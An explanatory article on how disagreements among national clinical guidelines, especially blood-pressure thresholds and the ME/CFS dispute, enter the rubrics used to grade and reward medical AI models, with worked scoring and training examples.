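# Conflicting national clinical guidelines in the rubrics that train and grade medical AI

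## How does a clinical guideline become part of an AI model's reward?

A 50-year-old man with a clinic blood pressure of 134/84 asks a chatbot whether he has high blood pressure. He does under the main American guideline, where stage 1 hypertension starts at 130/80, but not under the guideline for England's National Health Service, where the threshold is 140/90.

Each answer is correct in its own country. But developers increasingly grade medical answers, and sometimes train models, using a written list of what a good answer contains. Whoever writes that list has to choose "hypertension" or "not hypertension".

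### Guidelines and the bodies that issue them

A clinical guideline is a published set of recommendations on care from a government body, professional society or international organisation. Its writers take a practical question, such as at what blood pressure a doctor should start drugs, gather the relevant studies, and produce advice a doctor can use in a short appointment. Guidelines seldom bind doctors by law, but insurers, hospitals and examiners rely on them, as does anyone who has to write down what counts as a correct answer.

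The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) is a public body that advises the health service in England, and it must weigh the cost to the service as well as the benefit to the patient. The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) is a federally supported panel of volunteer experts that covers only screening, counselling and preventive medicines for people who have no symptoms of the disease in question. Most private insurers in the United States must cover the services it grades A or B at no charge to the patient.

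The American College of Cardiology (ACC), a professional society, and the American Heart Association (AHA), a charity, jointly write the main American guidelines on heart and vascular disease. The European Society of Cardiology (ESC) does similar work for national cardiac societies across Europe and around the Mediterranean, whose health systems differ considerably. The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, writes for its member states' health ministries, which may adopt, adapt or disregard its advice. Their different roles are one reason these organizations can draw different conclusions from the same trials.

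A recommendation usually comes with a statement of how far to trust it. The most widely used system for this, GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), gives two separate ratings. One is *certainty of evidence*, which is how confident the guideline body is in the estimated effect of an action, rated as very low, low, moderate or high. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and drops for faults such as biased methods, conflicting results or too few patients. Evidence from observational studies starts at low and can rise, for instance when the effect is very large.

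*Recommendation strength* is how firmly the body advises an action, usually "strong" or "conditional". A strong recommendation means that nearly all informed patients would want the action. A conditional one means that most would but a fair number would not, so doctor and patient should discuss it. Strength depends on the certainty of the evidence, the balance of benefit and harm, what patients value, and cost. A body can therefore strongly recommend something on poor evidence, such as a fairly safe treatment for a deadly disease, and two bodies can agree about the evidence but make recommendations of different strength. WHO and NICE both use GRADE, though NICE conveys strength through its verbs ("offer" is firmer than "consider"). The USPSTF has its own letter grades, and the cardiology societies use classes of recommendation and levels of evidence.

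### Scoring an answer with a rubric

A rubric is a list of criteria for grading answers to one question. Each criterion is a single checkable statement that carries positive points for content the writer wants or negative points for errors. A grader, usually a language model, decides yes or no on each. Suppose a doctor with the American guideline in mind writes this rubric for the man with the 134/84 reading, and the grader uses it to score two answers.

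| Criterion | Points | Answer A: "Yes, stage 1 hypertension" | Answer B: "No, below the threshold" |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that 134/84 is stage 1 hypertension | +5 | Yes | No |
| Advises confirming with readings at home | +3 | Yes | Yes |
| Suggests less salt and more exercise | +2 | Yes | Yes |
| Tells the patient he does not have hypertension | −4 | No | Yes |
| **Score** | | 10/10 = 1.0 | (3 + 2 − 4)/10 = 0.1 |

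The score is the points earned divided by the maximum positive points, here ten. A "yes" on a negative criterion means that the error is present. If the man lives in Leeds, answer B is correct, and the nine points it misses are a false penalty. A false penalty is the points an answer loses when it is correct in the patient's jurisdiction but the criterion assumes another. The rubric also does not record either GRADE rating. Five points show how important the doctor considers the statement, which may not match how certain the evidence is or how strongly any body recommends acting on it.

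HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, applies this method to 5,000 health conversations. *MedDialogRubrics* (Gong, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that it has 48,562 criteria, or about ten per conversation. The 262 physicians who helped build it worked over 11 months, which *Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026) cites to show how expensive such criteria are. The conversations cover seven themes, including emergency referrals, global health and responding under uncertainty.

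Each conversation ends with a user message, and the model under test writes the next reply. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), a Japanese adaptation, describes the rest of the design. Every criterion belongs to one of five axes (accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality and instruction following). The score for a conversation is the fraction in the table above, and a model's overall score is the average across conversations, clipped to between 0 and 1.

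Physicians wrote most of the criteria for a single conversation each, but 34 "consensus" criteria recur across many. OpenAI used these 34 to check its automatic grader against doctors. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reports that the file for that check holds 60,896 physician grades on 29,511 model responses. The check is a good test of whether the grader applies a criterion as a doctor would, but it cannot show whether the criterion suits the patient's country, because the grader only compares the answer with the criterion.

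### From a score to a reward

In reinforcement learning a model produces answers, receives a number for each, and changes so as to get higher numbers. That number is the reward. For mathematics or code a program can compute it by checking the result. Medical conversation has no such program, and Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, proposed using the rubric in its place. Their basic formula is

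$$r(x,\hat{y}) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j(x,\hat{y})}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

where *x* is the question, *ŷ* the model's answer, *k* the number of criteria, and *w*ⱼ the weight of criterion *j*. The term *c*ⱼ is 1 if the grader finds the criterion met and 0 if not. Dividing by the total weight makes rewards comparable between questions with long and short rubrics.

In their experiments, an "essential" criterion had a weight of 1.0, an "important" one 0.7 and an "optional" one 0.3. Errors to avoid, or "pitfalls", had a weight of 0.9. For this calculation they phrased pitfalls positively ("avoids misinformation"), so an answer that makes an error loses that criterion's weight but never scores below zero. Under this method, the −4 line would become "avoids telling the patient he does not have hypertension" with a weight of 4, and answer B in the table would score 5/14, or about 0.36. That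 is higher than 0.1 but still far below answer A's 1.0.

Other teams calculate the reward differently. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *InfiMed-ORBIT*, add up the signed points without dividing. Yang and colleagues count +1 for each desired criterion met and −1 for each error, then average. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the common form as a weighted sum of criterion scores. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the grader the whole rubric and having it return one rating from 1 to 10. This method did best in their main comparison, with a relative gain of up to 31% on HealthBench over training on a grader's rating without any rubric. However, how much a missed criterion lowers the rating then depends on the grader.

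All of these projects train with a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization. For each question the model writes several different answers, sixteen in *Rubrics as Rewards* and eight in *Health-SCORE*. The grader scores them all, and the training program subtracts the group's average from each reward and, in the usual form, divides by the spread:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma}$$

Here *R*ᵢ is the reward of answer *i*, *R̄* is the group's average reward and *σ* is its standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive *A* more likely and answers with a negative *A* less likely. Another term commonly keeps the model close to its starting version.

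In this example, the invented rubric scores four answers to the blood-pressure question. Three describe the reading as stage 1 hypertension: one meets every positive criterion (1.0), one omits diet and exercise (0.8), and one omits home readings (0.7). The fourth is answer B, at 0.1. The average is 0.65, and the standardised values are about +1.0, +0.4, +0.1 and −1.6. The program therefore slightly reinforces the answer that omits home readings, which is a real omission in either country, and makes its largest adjustment against answer B, which is correct in Leeds.

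Sampling more answers does not dilute a bad criterion because, as Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConRub-Med*, an incorrect criterion applies to every answer the model samples for that question. However, the criterion affects the model only while some of its answers still follow the other guideline. If all the answers in a group call 134/84 hypertension, each receives the same five points, which the subtraction cancels out. A group with identical rewards gives the model no direction.

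### How the guideline gets into the criterion

The oldest route is through the doctors who write rubrics from what they already know. A cardiologist in Ohio can write that hypertension starts at 130/80 without opening a guideline, because she has worked with that number for years, and she may not think of it as American. *Position* (2026), a paper on medical AI and treatment outcomes, matched 881 of the 1,135 criteria in HealthBench Professional, a companion to HealthBench built from clinicians' own chats, to a supporting guideline passage. Hisada and colleagues had to replace the AHA's blood-pressure stages with those of the Japanese Society of Hypertension before a HealthBench rubric made sense in Japan.

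Sometimes the wording of a question suggests which country's guidelines apply. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reprints a HealthBench conversation in which an emergency physician wants to confirm recent updates to "BLS and ACLS". The AHA calls advanced resuscitation ACLS, while the European Resuscitation Council calls it ALS. A doctor writing criteria could reasonably take the term as a sign that American guidance applies, though hospitals in many other countries also teach the American course. The man with the 134/84 reading gives no such clue, so the doctor relies on their own practice.

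Some teams give doctors more guidance in writing criteria and check their work. For the Chinese benchmark *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), physicians wrote criteria based on the scenario, guidelines and local practice. Senior clinicians then audited about a fifth of the cases for agreement with Chinese and international guidelines. This process makes the intended country clear, but an auditor must still choose between the Chinese and international guidelines when they conflict.

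In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), also from Chinese hospitals, physicians match the wording of each criterion to the certainty of the evidence, so that "should be considered" and "diagnostic of" are different criteria. This keeps some of the information about certainty that a yes-or-no check discards. The physicians also declare ties to organisations that develop guidelines, and anyone with a direct conflict of interest takes no part in the final decision on the criterion concerned.

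Having doctors write rubrics is slow and expensive, so a second method starts from an existing reference answer to each question. Gunjal and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write about 20,000 medical rubrics this way. One of their examples concerns a 65 kg man with severe metabolic acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood. The textbook formula gives a total bicarbonate deficit of 780 milliequivalents. The reference answer recommends giving only about 150 in the first four hours, citing "safe clinical guidelines" without naming any.

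In the rubric, the 150 becomes an essential criterion with the top weight of five, and the mention of guidelines is gone. The instructions to GPT-4o encourage this omission by requiring every criterion to be self-contained, so that a reader without expertise need not consult anything else. That requirement is sensible for grading, but it also means the grader receives a figure from one body's guideline as plain fact.

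Machine-written rubrics are attractive because they are cheaper than physician-written ones and work about as well when they are based on reference answers. On 1,000 held-out HealthBench conversations, Gunjal and colleagues' model scored 35.9% after training on machine-written rubrics generated from reference answers and 34.8% after training on physician-written rubrics. It scored 32.0% when the machine-written rubrics were generated without reference answers. Much of the rubrics' value evidently comes from the expertise in the reference answers, so they also take on the national guidelines which that expertise reflects.

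A third route skips the reference answer and has a model draft criteria from guideline text. Chen, Maiga and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation*, use such rubrics to evaluate and revise answers, not to train a model, but the output has the same form as a training rubric. Their system works as follows:

1. A model turns the patient's question into three to five searches over approved sites. The guideline group puts the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), WHO, NICE and the Merck Manuals in one pool.
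2. A second step merges the top five passages into one block of evidence, noting any conflicts between sources.
3. A third breaks the block into standalone facts.
4. Further steps write criteria from the facts, with up to ten points for matters of accuracy, then add what is missing and delete whatever the facts do not support.

Chen and colleagues say the merging step "resolves conflicts across sources". That is appropriate when a careless web page gives a wrong dose, but the choice between 130/80 and 140/90 depends on where the patient lives. The printed instructions have a model look for missing demographics, medical history and severity of symptoms, but they don't mention the patient's country. Once a threshold has become a standalone fact, it is no longer labelled with the body that issued it. If the merged evidence keeps only one threshold, the last step will remove a criterion that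 allows for the other, as unsupported.

Human review can come after drafting, as when Gong and colleagues have clinical experts filter and refine machine-drafted criteria that list the questions a doctor must ask. The disease profiles behind the cases draw on NICE guidelines, the American reference work UpToDate, textbooks and Baidu's health encyclopedia, so the reviewers start from material that already combines sources from different countries.

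Models can also write new criteria from existing ones. Wang and colleagues start with about 4,000 HealthBench cases. For each new consultation, their system finds similar cases and criteria, and a model uses them as examples to write a new rubric. The consultations come from Chinese dialogue collections, so a criterion that a physician wrote with one health system in mind can become the pattern for a patient in another. With about 2,000 training dialogues, the method raised a small model's score on HealthBench-Hard, the 1,000 most difficult conversations in the same benchmark, from 7.0 to 27.5.

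Zhu and colleagues guard against a single model's mistakes by having three models propose criteria independently and keeping only those that all three support. This would still let through an assumption about the patient's country that the models share.

A criterion can also leave the guideline unspecified. Yang and colleagues condensed HealthBench criteria into 29 reusable ones and trained on them. One requires the response to be "according to the latest clinical guidelines" for the condition, without naming a body or country. The grader therefore has to choose a guideline each time it grades an answer. For the man's reading of 134/84, a grading model could accept "yes" or "no" under that criterion, depending on which guideline it treats as the latest applicable one.

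## Why do guideline bodies disagree when they read the same studies?

The choice of guideline matters for high blood pressure because guidelines often give different advice. *Consistency of Recommendations for Evaluation and Management of Hypertension* (Alper, Price and colleagues, 2019) compared eight guidelines from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and Europe on 71 narrow questions, each with a defined group of patients, an action and an alternative. Raters coded whether each guideline favoured the action, opposed it or found the evidence insufficient, and how strong its recommendation was. The guidelines agreed in both direction and strength on 22 (32%) of the 68 questions that at least two of them addressed. They agreed in direction only on 18 and differed in direction on 28 (41%).

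Those 28 include questions on which some bodies gave advice and others found too little evidence, so not all of them are direct contradictions. Finnish guideline experts, who had not seen the results, rated 48 of the questions as highly important, and the guidelines differed in direction on 17 of those. Full agreement was most common on matters such as using the right size of cuff.

Other groups agreed even less often with WHO's 2020 advice on chest imaging for COVID-19. Yaacoub, Chamseddine and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the concordance of recommendations across guidelines on chest imaging*, found that only eight of 44 recommendations from other groups on roughly the same questions matched WHO's in direction and strength. Most of the rest differed only in strength, which the researchers usually had to infer from words like "should" and "may". The guidelines were also written hurriedly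 in the first months of the pandemic, so the figure probably overstates how often established bodies disagree.

### Six causes

Guideline bodies can disagree because each panel has to decide which trials to count. In 2014 the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality reviewed graded exercise therapy, a programme of gradually increasing activity, for chronic fatigue syndrome. Four trials showed improvement on three outcomes. In 2016 the agency repeated the analysis without three trials that had used a loose definition of the illness, and no evidence of effectiveness remained. Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG) describes the two analyses in *Myalgic encephalomyelitis / Chronic fatigue syndrome (ME/CFS)* (2023).

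Guidelines written at different times can draw on different evidence. The eight blood-pressure guidelines included a European one from 2013 and an American one from 2017. SPRINT, a large American trial, found in 2015 that aiming for a lower blood pressure than usual prevented more heart disease and deaths, but this was too late for the European panel to use.

**Different weights on benefit and harm.** *A Sheaf Model of Contradictions and Disagreements* (Zadrozny and Garbayo, 2018) quotes three medical bodies' breast-screening advice for women aged 50 to 74 at average risk, taken from a US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention table that compares seven bodies. One recommended a mammogram and a physical examination every year, another a mammogram every two years, and the third a yearly mammogram until 54 and then a choice. Differences between patients can't explain the disagreement, since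 all three were advising on the same group of women. More frequent screening finds some cancers earlier but produces more false alarms, and much of the disagreement is about how many false alarms a panel will accept for each cancer found early.

**Cost.** NICE committees consider "the balance of benefits, harms and costs". Their unit of benefit is the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, which is one year of life in full health. A year at half of full health counts as 0.5, so a treatment that raises someone from 0.6 to 0.8 for five years gains 1 QALY. The committee then compares the new option (1) with the existing one (0):

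$$\text{cost per QALY gained} = \frac{\text{cost}_1 - \text{cost}_0}{\text{QALYs}_1 - \text{QALYs}_0}$$

For many years, NICE's usual cost-effectiveness limit was £20,000–£30,000 per QALY. In December 2025, the British government announced that the limit for new medicines would rise to £25,000–£35,000. The USPSTF, by contrast, does not consider cost in its recommendations.

Suppose a screening test costs an extra £400 per person and gains an average of 0.01 QALYs, or about four days of full health. That is £40,000 per QALY, which NICE would normally consider too much. The USPSTF would ask only whether the four days outweigh the harms of the test, and could well recommend it. American insurers would then have to pay for it.

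Guideline bodies can disagree because the populations they serve differ in baseline risk and resources. A drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a quarter prevents five heart attacks in a group of 100 people if 20 of them would otherwise have had one, but only one if four would have. The side effects are the same in both groups. WHO recommends vaccinating newborns against tuberculosis where the disease is common, while the United States does not vaccinate routinely because few American babies will ever encounter it.

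Available resources also affect what guidelines recommend. For some years WHO advised starting HIV drugs once a patient's count of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, fell below 350 per cubic millimetre. Zadrozny and Garbayo recount that American guidelines recommended treatment even above 500. Many of the countries WHO advises did not have enough drugs for patients who were already seriously ill.

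**Panel membership.** Who is on the panel matters most when there are few studies. NICE's *Rationale and impact*, which explains the reasoning behind its 2021 guideline on chronic fatigue syndrome, often cites the committee's own experience. The committee relied on that experience when it advised doctors to suspect the illness after six weeks of symptoms in adults, and other members might have chosen eight. A panel's working rules can also influence its advice. *The relation between methods and recommendations in clinical practice guidelines* found that less rigorous guidelines on blood pressure and cholesterol tended to recommend more aggressive treatment, though it covered too few guidelines to be sure.

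### How two panels can agree on the facts and still differ

Panels that use the GRADE rating system are supposed to move from the studies to a recommendation using an *evidence-to-decision* framework, a form on which they record a judgement about each factor that matters to the decision. Yaacoub and colleagues list nine factors: desirable effects, undesirable effects, the balance between them, certainty of the evidence, what patients value, resource use, equity, acceptability and feasibility. The panel then chooses the recommendation's direction and strength, with no formula for combining the nine judgements.

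Two panels can accept the same evidence and still give opposite advice if they weigh the outcomes differently. Suppose a tablet prevents 10 strokes and causes 15 serious bleeds for every 1,000 people who take it for five years, and both panels accept these numbers with high certainty. The first panel believes that patients consider a stroke three times as bad as a bleed, so it concludes that the tablet does more good than harm (10 × 3 − 15 = +15, counted in bleeds). The second believes that patients consider them equally bad, so it concludes that the tablet does more harm than good (10 − 15 = −5). Real panels seldom do this sum explicitly, but any panel that recommends for or against the tablet has implicitly judged how bad a stroke is compared with a bleed.

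Yaacoub and colleagues distinguish three ways panels can differ at this stage: they may consider different factors, use different evidence about the same factor, or judge the same evidence differently. Outsiders often cannot tell which of these explains a disagreement. The researchers hoped to find out for the disagreements over chest scans, but the published WHO guidance lacked the necessary detail. Even in Ireland, where national policy recommends methods based on GRADE, only four of the eight guidelines that Chong, Sharp and colleagues (2023) examined in *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* came with a completed framework.

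### The dispute over chronic fatigue syndrome

The reasons for disagreement over myalgic encephalomyelitis/chronic fatigue syndrome (ME/CFS) are unusually easy to see because both sides have published them at length. ME/CFS is a disabling long-term illness with no known cause and no diagnostic test. Its most distinctive symptom is post-exertional malaise, a worsening of symptoms after physical or mental effort that can last for days.

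The argument is about cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a talking therapy that works on thoughts and habits, and graded exercise therapy, the activity programme described above. The largest trial of either is PACE, a British study of 641 patients that reported its main results in 2011. It compared specialist medical care alone with the same care plus CBT, graded exercise or pacing, in which patients learn to stay within their limits.

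In 2007 NICE told doctors to offer both CBT and graded exercise to people with mild or moderate illness. In 2021 it advised against graded exercise and restricted CBT to helping people manage symptoms and distress. Eighteen months later IQWiG found a "hint", its lowest level of certainty, that CBT benefits people with mild to moderate illness in the short and medium term. It reached no verdict on graded exercise.

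IQWiG assesses benefit, and it stresses that in Germany only the scientific societies make treatment recommendations. *ARCagent* (Chen, 2026), a question-answering system built around this dispute, is therefore not quite right to treat the two documents as contradictory guidelines. The German societies' own guideline, from November 2022, is close to NICE's. It firmly rejects exercise programmes that treat the illness as a loss of fitness, and says that doctors can offer behavioural therapy, especially for accompanying symptoms. Some of the societies attached a dissent that criticised the guideline's reliance on NICE.

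Still, NICE and IQWiG read PACE differently, starting with whether its patients had the right illness. PACE recruited under a definition that does not require post-exertional malaise. NICE reviewed 55 trials of non-drug treatments and lowered its certainty in those that had not required the symptom. IQWiG excluded more trials than NICE but ended up trusting PACE more. It began with the same 55 trials and 30 drug trials, and set aside 77 of the 85 because they neither required post-exertional malaise nor reported how many patients had it. But it accepted any trial in which at least 80% of patients had the symptom, and PACE qualified with 84%. NICE used a threshold of 94% when it checked whether this issue affected the results, according to White, Abbey and colleagues (2023), in *Anomalies in the review process and interpretation of the evidence*.

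They also looked at different follow-up times. PACE's planned comparison was at 12 months, when patients given CBT or graded exercise were doing better than those given specialist care alone. At two and a half years the groups no longer differed. In its *Evidence reviews for the non-pharmacological management of ME/CFS* (2021), NICE set out to use the longest follow-up available, which for PACE was the two-and-a-half-year result. IQWiG reported each period separately and found no hint of a benefit from CBT in the longer term.

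White and colleagues object that 44% of the patients had taken a further course of one of the trial's therapies by the later date, so the other groups may have caught up. This is a good reason not to conclude that the therapies don't work, but it does not show that their benefits last, which is what someone with a long-term illness most wants to know.

The two bodies were closer on the reliability of patients' own reports. Patients in PACE knew which therapy they were getting and rated their own fatigue, which can make a treatment look more effective than it is. IQWiG rated the trial at high risk of bias, which is partly why it found only a hint of benefit. NICE rated the certainty of the evidence on CBT as low or very low. Most of its comparisons with usual care showed no important difference, with some benefit for activity levels and mixed results for fatigue. White and colleagues reply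 that the illness itself is diagnosed from patients' reports, so it is inconsistent to distrust such reports as outcomes.

The sharpest split was over harm from graded exercise. IQWiG describes patient surveys with more than 4,000 respondents in which an average of 51% said they got worse after it and about 32% said they improved. It considered such surveys unreliable because people with bad experiences may be more likely to answer. But it found that the trials had recorded harms too poorly to rule them out, so it left the question open. NICE gave weight to patient interviews and its committee's experience, and concluded that nobody should be offered a programme with fixed increases in activity. White and colleagues point to a meta-analysis of ten trials that found no excess harm, although more patients dropped out of follow-up after graded exercise (11% against 7%).

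The two evidence reviews are surprisingly similar. IQWiG calls its findings "basically similar" to those of earlier assessments, including NICE's, which also found benefits from both therapies on several outcomes. Most of the disagreement arose after the evidence was reviewed. IQWiG could say that it didn't know whether graded exercise was safe, without having to recommend for or against it. NICE had to tell doctors what to do, and chose to protect patients from a possible harm even though this meant withholding a possible benefit. Its advice on CBT also reflects patients' objection to having the therapy presented as a cure, which no trial could resolve.

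Researchers still disagree about NICE's ME/CFS guideline. White and colleagues, a group of 51 researchers that includes three who led the PACE trial, allege eight anomalies in NICE's process. Barry, Kelley and colleagues, who include the chair and vice-chair of the NICE committee, reply in *NICE guideline on ME/CFS* that the criticisms rest on misreadings. Both sides therefore have a stake in the dispute. One point of disagreement is what graded exercise involved. White and colleagues say that therapists in the trials negotiated each increase with the patient, but Vink and Partyka-Vink (2025), in *The PACE Trial's GET Manual for Therapists Exposes the Fixed Incremental Nature*, argue from the trial's own manual that the increases were fixed.

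The committee was also divided. White and colleagues report that three of its clinicians resigned before publication. *Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2025), a study of public attitudes to the illness, reports that four members resigned.

### Strong advice on weak evidence

When the evidence is poor, panels have to rely more on their own judgement. Under GRADE, they should then make conditional recommendations, with five exceptions. These include life-threatening illness and treatments whose harms are certain but whose benefits are doubtful, which a panel may strongly recommend against.

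Panels often make strong recommendations on low-certainty evidence anyway. *Discordant and inappropriate discordant recommendations in consensus and evidence based guidelines* (Yao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) examined 12 ACC/AHA guidelines and 69 from the American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO). Pairs of reviewers recorded the strength of each recommendation and the certainty of its evidence, then judged whether the strong recommendations with low-certainty evidence fitted any of the five exceptions.

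| | ACC/AHA | ASCO |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations examined | 1,434 | 1,094 |
| With low-certainty evidence | 504 | 404 |
| Of these, strong | 232 (46%) | 122 (30%) |
| Strong and within an exception | 26 | 40 |

Panels were more likely to make strong recommendations on low-certainty evidence when they said they had relied on expert consensus. In the cardiology guidelines, 58% of consensus recommendations with low-certainty evidence were strong, compared with 38% of those the panels labelled evidence-based.

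Chong and colleagues found a still higher rate in Ireland. They analysed 202 recommendations from the eight national guidelines, out of 29, that used GRADE. Of the 151 strong recommendations, 96 (64%) were based on low-certainty evidence, very low-certainty evidence or no studies. However, half of the guidelines dealt with emergencies such as sepsis and severe bleeding during surgery, where good trials are scarce and delay can kill. Of the strong recommendations with weak but assessable evidence, the researchers could fit about 73% into one of the five exceptions, though none of the guidelines included that justification.

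These figures make panels look somewhat more reckless than they are. One of Yao and colleagues' examples of an inappropriate strong recommendation is that doctors should calculate and discuss a patient's individual risks before a heart-valve procedure. Nobody will run a trial of that, and few people would want the advice weakened. ACC/AHA and ASCO also use their own rating systems, so Yao and colleagues judged them by rules they had not adopted.

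But a recommendation can be labeled "strong" even when the evidence behind it is poor. Two bodies can read the same poor studies and issue strong recommendations in opposite directions. A doctor who writes a rubric from either guideline could reasonably give that guideline's recommendation the maximum points.

### Fact, values and circumstances

Some of these disagreements are about *fact*, such as whether graded exercise harms people with post-exertional malaise or whether the benefits of CBT last. Differences in which trials a panel includes, how it appraises them and when it searched mostly fall into this category. More evidence could settle these disagreements because both sides are making a prediction about the same patients, and at least one of them is wrong. A trial that recruited only people with post-exertional malaise and recorded every relapse would weaken the case made by either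 NICE or its critics.

New evidence can resolve a disagreement between guideline bodies, as it did over when to start HIV treatment. The START trial, which reported in 2015, assigned more than 4,600 people with HIV and CD4 counts above 500 either to start drugs immediately or to wait. Those who started immediately had fewer than half as many serious illnesses and deaths. WHO removed its CD4 threshold for starting treatment the same year, which brought its advice into line with American guidelines.

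Research alone can't settle disagreements about *values*. The two panels with the stroke tablet already accept the same numbers, and a bigger trial would only make those numbers more precise. The limit on what a health service will pay for a QALY is a value judgement, as is the number of false alarms that is acceptable for each cancer caught early. Research can help a little, for instance by measuring how much patients fear a stroke compared with a bleed, but it can't decide whether the patient's preferences should outrank those of the taxpayer who funds the treatment. How much proof to require before giving firm advice is also a value judgement, though it matters less when the evidence is better.

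Panel membership can belong to either group or both, because a different set of members may know different facts or care about different outcomes. The NICE committee's resignations probably involved both kinds of difference.

Guidelines that differ because of local *circumstances* may not disagree at all. WHO's advice to vaccinate newborns where tuberculosis is common and the American decision not to vaccinate routinely can both be correct, because the babies face different risks. Recommendations can also differ because countries have different drug supplies, prices and numbers of scanners. In these cases there is no dispute for more evidence to resolve, and better local data could even make two sound recommendations differ more.

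## What criteria follow from different blood-pressure and cholesterol thresholds?

The dispute over blood pressure is largely about values. The risk of dying from heart disease or stroke roughly doubles with each rise of 20 mmHg (millimetres of mercury) in systolic pressure, the first number in a reading, above about 115, with no jump at 130 or 140. Townsend (2025), a hypertension specialist, therefore argues in *Debate on the 2025 Guideline for the Prevention, Detection, Evaluation, and Management* that "hypertension" means the level above which treatment does more good than harm. Panels can set that level differently while agreeing about the risk. American panels have also moved it over time. Their first national guideline, in 1977, recommended drugs from a diastolic pressure (the second number) of 105, and the American diagnosis now starts at 80.

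### Five guidelines on four points

The thresholds below are clinic readings in mmHg unless the table gives another setting. JSH is the Japanese Society of Hypertension, and "risk" is the estimated chance of cardiovascular disease, such as a heart attack or stroke, within ten years.

| Guideline | Hypertension starts at | Drugs start at | Target | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACC/AHA 2025 | 130/80 | 140/90 for everyone; 130/80 with cardiovascular disease, diabetes, kidney disease or risk of 7.5%; 130/80 for others after 3–6 months of lifestyle change | Below 130/80, with encouragement to go below 120 systolic | Average of two or more readings on two or more occasions, confirmed outside the clinic |
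| ESC 2024 | 140/90 | 140/90; 130/80 after 3 months of lifestyle change if risk is high (usually 10%) | 120–129 systolic, if tolerated | Confirmed outside the clinic |
| NICE NG136 | 140/90, and 135/85 outside the clinic | 160/100 for everyone; 140/90 with diabetes, kidney disease, organ damage or risk of 10%; optional at 140/90 for lower-risk adults under 60 | Below 140/90, or 150/90 from age 80 | Portable monitor worn through the day, or home readings for at least 4 days |
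| WHO 2021 | 140/90 | 140/90; 130 systolic with cardiovascular disease, diabetes, kidney disease or high risk | Below 140/90; below 130 systolic for the higher-risk groups | Readings on two different days |
| JSH 2025 | 140/90, or 135/85 at home | 140/90; 130/80 if risk is high and lifestyle change fails | Below 130/80, or 125/75 at home | Home readings take priority over clinic readings |

Only the American bodies diagnose hypertension at 130/80. By their definition, 46.7% of American adults had hypertension between 2017 and 2020, according to the current ACC/AHA *Guideline for the Prevention, Detection, Evaluation and Management of High Blood Pressure in Adults* (Jones, Ferdinand and colleagues, 2025).

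The guidelines split differently on treatment targets than on diagnostic thresholds. ESC and JSH diagnose hypertension at 140/90 but set targets about as low as the American guideline's. A low-risk 60-year-old who already takes blood-pressure tablets and has a reading of 134/84 has therefore met her target under NICE and WHO but missed it under ESC, JSH and the American guideline. A rubric writer can't settle both the diagnosis and the target by classifying a patient as "European".

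Europe also has more than one guideline. PCRonline's *A review of the 2024 ESC Guidelines on elevated blood pressure* notes that the European Society of Hypertension (ESH) took no part in the ESC guideline and had issued its own the year before. The ESH guideline calls a reading of 134/84 "high-normal", while the ESC guideline calls it "elevated". "Elevated" means 120–139 systolic or 70–89 diastolic to the ESC, 130–139 or 80–89 to the JSH, and 120–129 with a diastolic pressure below 80 to the ACC/AHA. A grader using an ACC/AHA criterion would therefore mark "elevated" as the wrong category for 134/84.

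NICE is the only one of the five known to have changed its advice in 2026. Its *Update information* records that in February it added a recommendation to offer healthy-living advice to people with raised blood pressure but not hypertension. Until then, its specific instruction for people whose clinic reading was too low for a diagnosis was to measure again within five years, or sooner if the reading was still raised. The American Heart Association's *2025 High Blood Pressure Guideline* page showed no revision to the American text as of July 2026.

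### One patient, five rubrics

A 45-year-old woman has clinic readings that average 134/84 over several visits. She has no cardiovascular disease, diabetes or kidney disease, and her risk is low on any calculator. She asks whether she has high blood pressure and what she should do about it. A careful doctor working from each guideline might write these criteria:

| Guideline | Positive criterion | Negative criterion | Incompatible with |
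|---|---|---|---|
| ACC/AHA | Tells her she has stage 1 hypertension | Tells her she does not have hypertension | ESC, NICE, JSH; WHO after 3–6 months |
| ESC | Classes her reading as elevated, short of hypertension | Diagnoses hypertension | ACC/AHA |
| NICE | Explains that she is below 140/90 and offers healthy-living advice | Diagnoses hypertension or offers drugs | ACC/AHA |
| WHO | Explains that low-risk adults start drugs at 140/90 | Recommends drugs at her present reading | ACC/AHA after 3–6 months |
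| JSH | Classes her reading as elevated and advises measuring at home | Diagnoses hypertension | ACC/AHA |

Of the ten possible pairs among the five guidelines, four conflict so that no single diagnosis and treatment plan can satisfy both, and all four include the ACC/AHA guideline. The other four bodies would accept a reply saying that her blood pressure is higher than ideal but not hypertension, and that she should work on her diet and exercise and keep checking it. Hisada and colleagues replaced the American stages with Japanese ones in their adapted rubrics, which changed whether a patient like this one counts as having hypertension.

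At her first visit, the five bodies disagree mostly about what to call her condition. All of them would start with lifestyle changes, and none would prescribe medication yet. PracticeUpdate, a news service for doctors, says that low-risk adults with elevated blood pressure are common and that lifestyle changes are particularly important for them.

The guidelines disagree about treatment later, if she cuts down on salt, exercises for six months and still averages 134/84. The ACC/AHA panel then recommends drugs but the other four do not, so she may take a daily tablet for decades if she lives in Ohio and none if she lives in Leeds. A rubric writer following any of those four could penalise the American advice. A model trained with both kinds of rubric would be rewarded for opposite answers to the same question.

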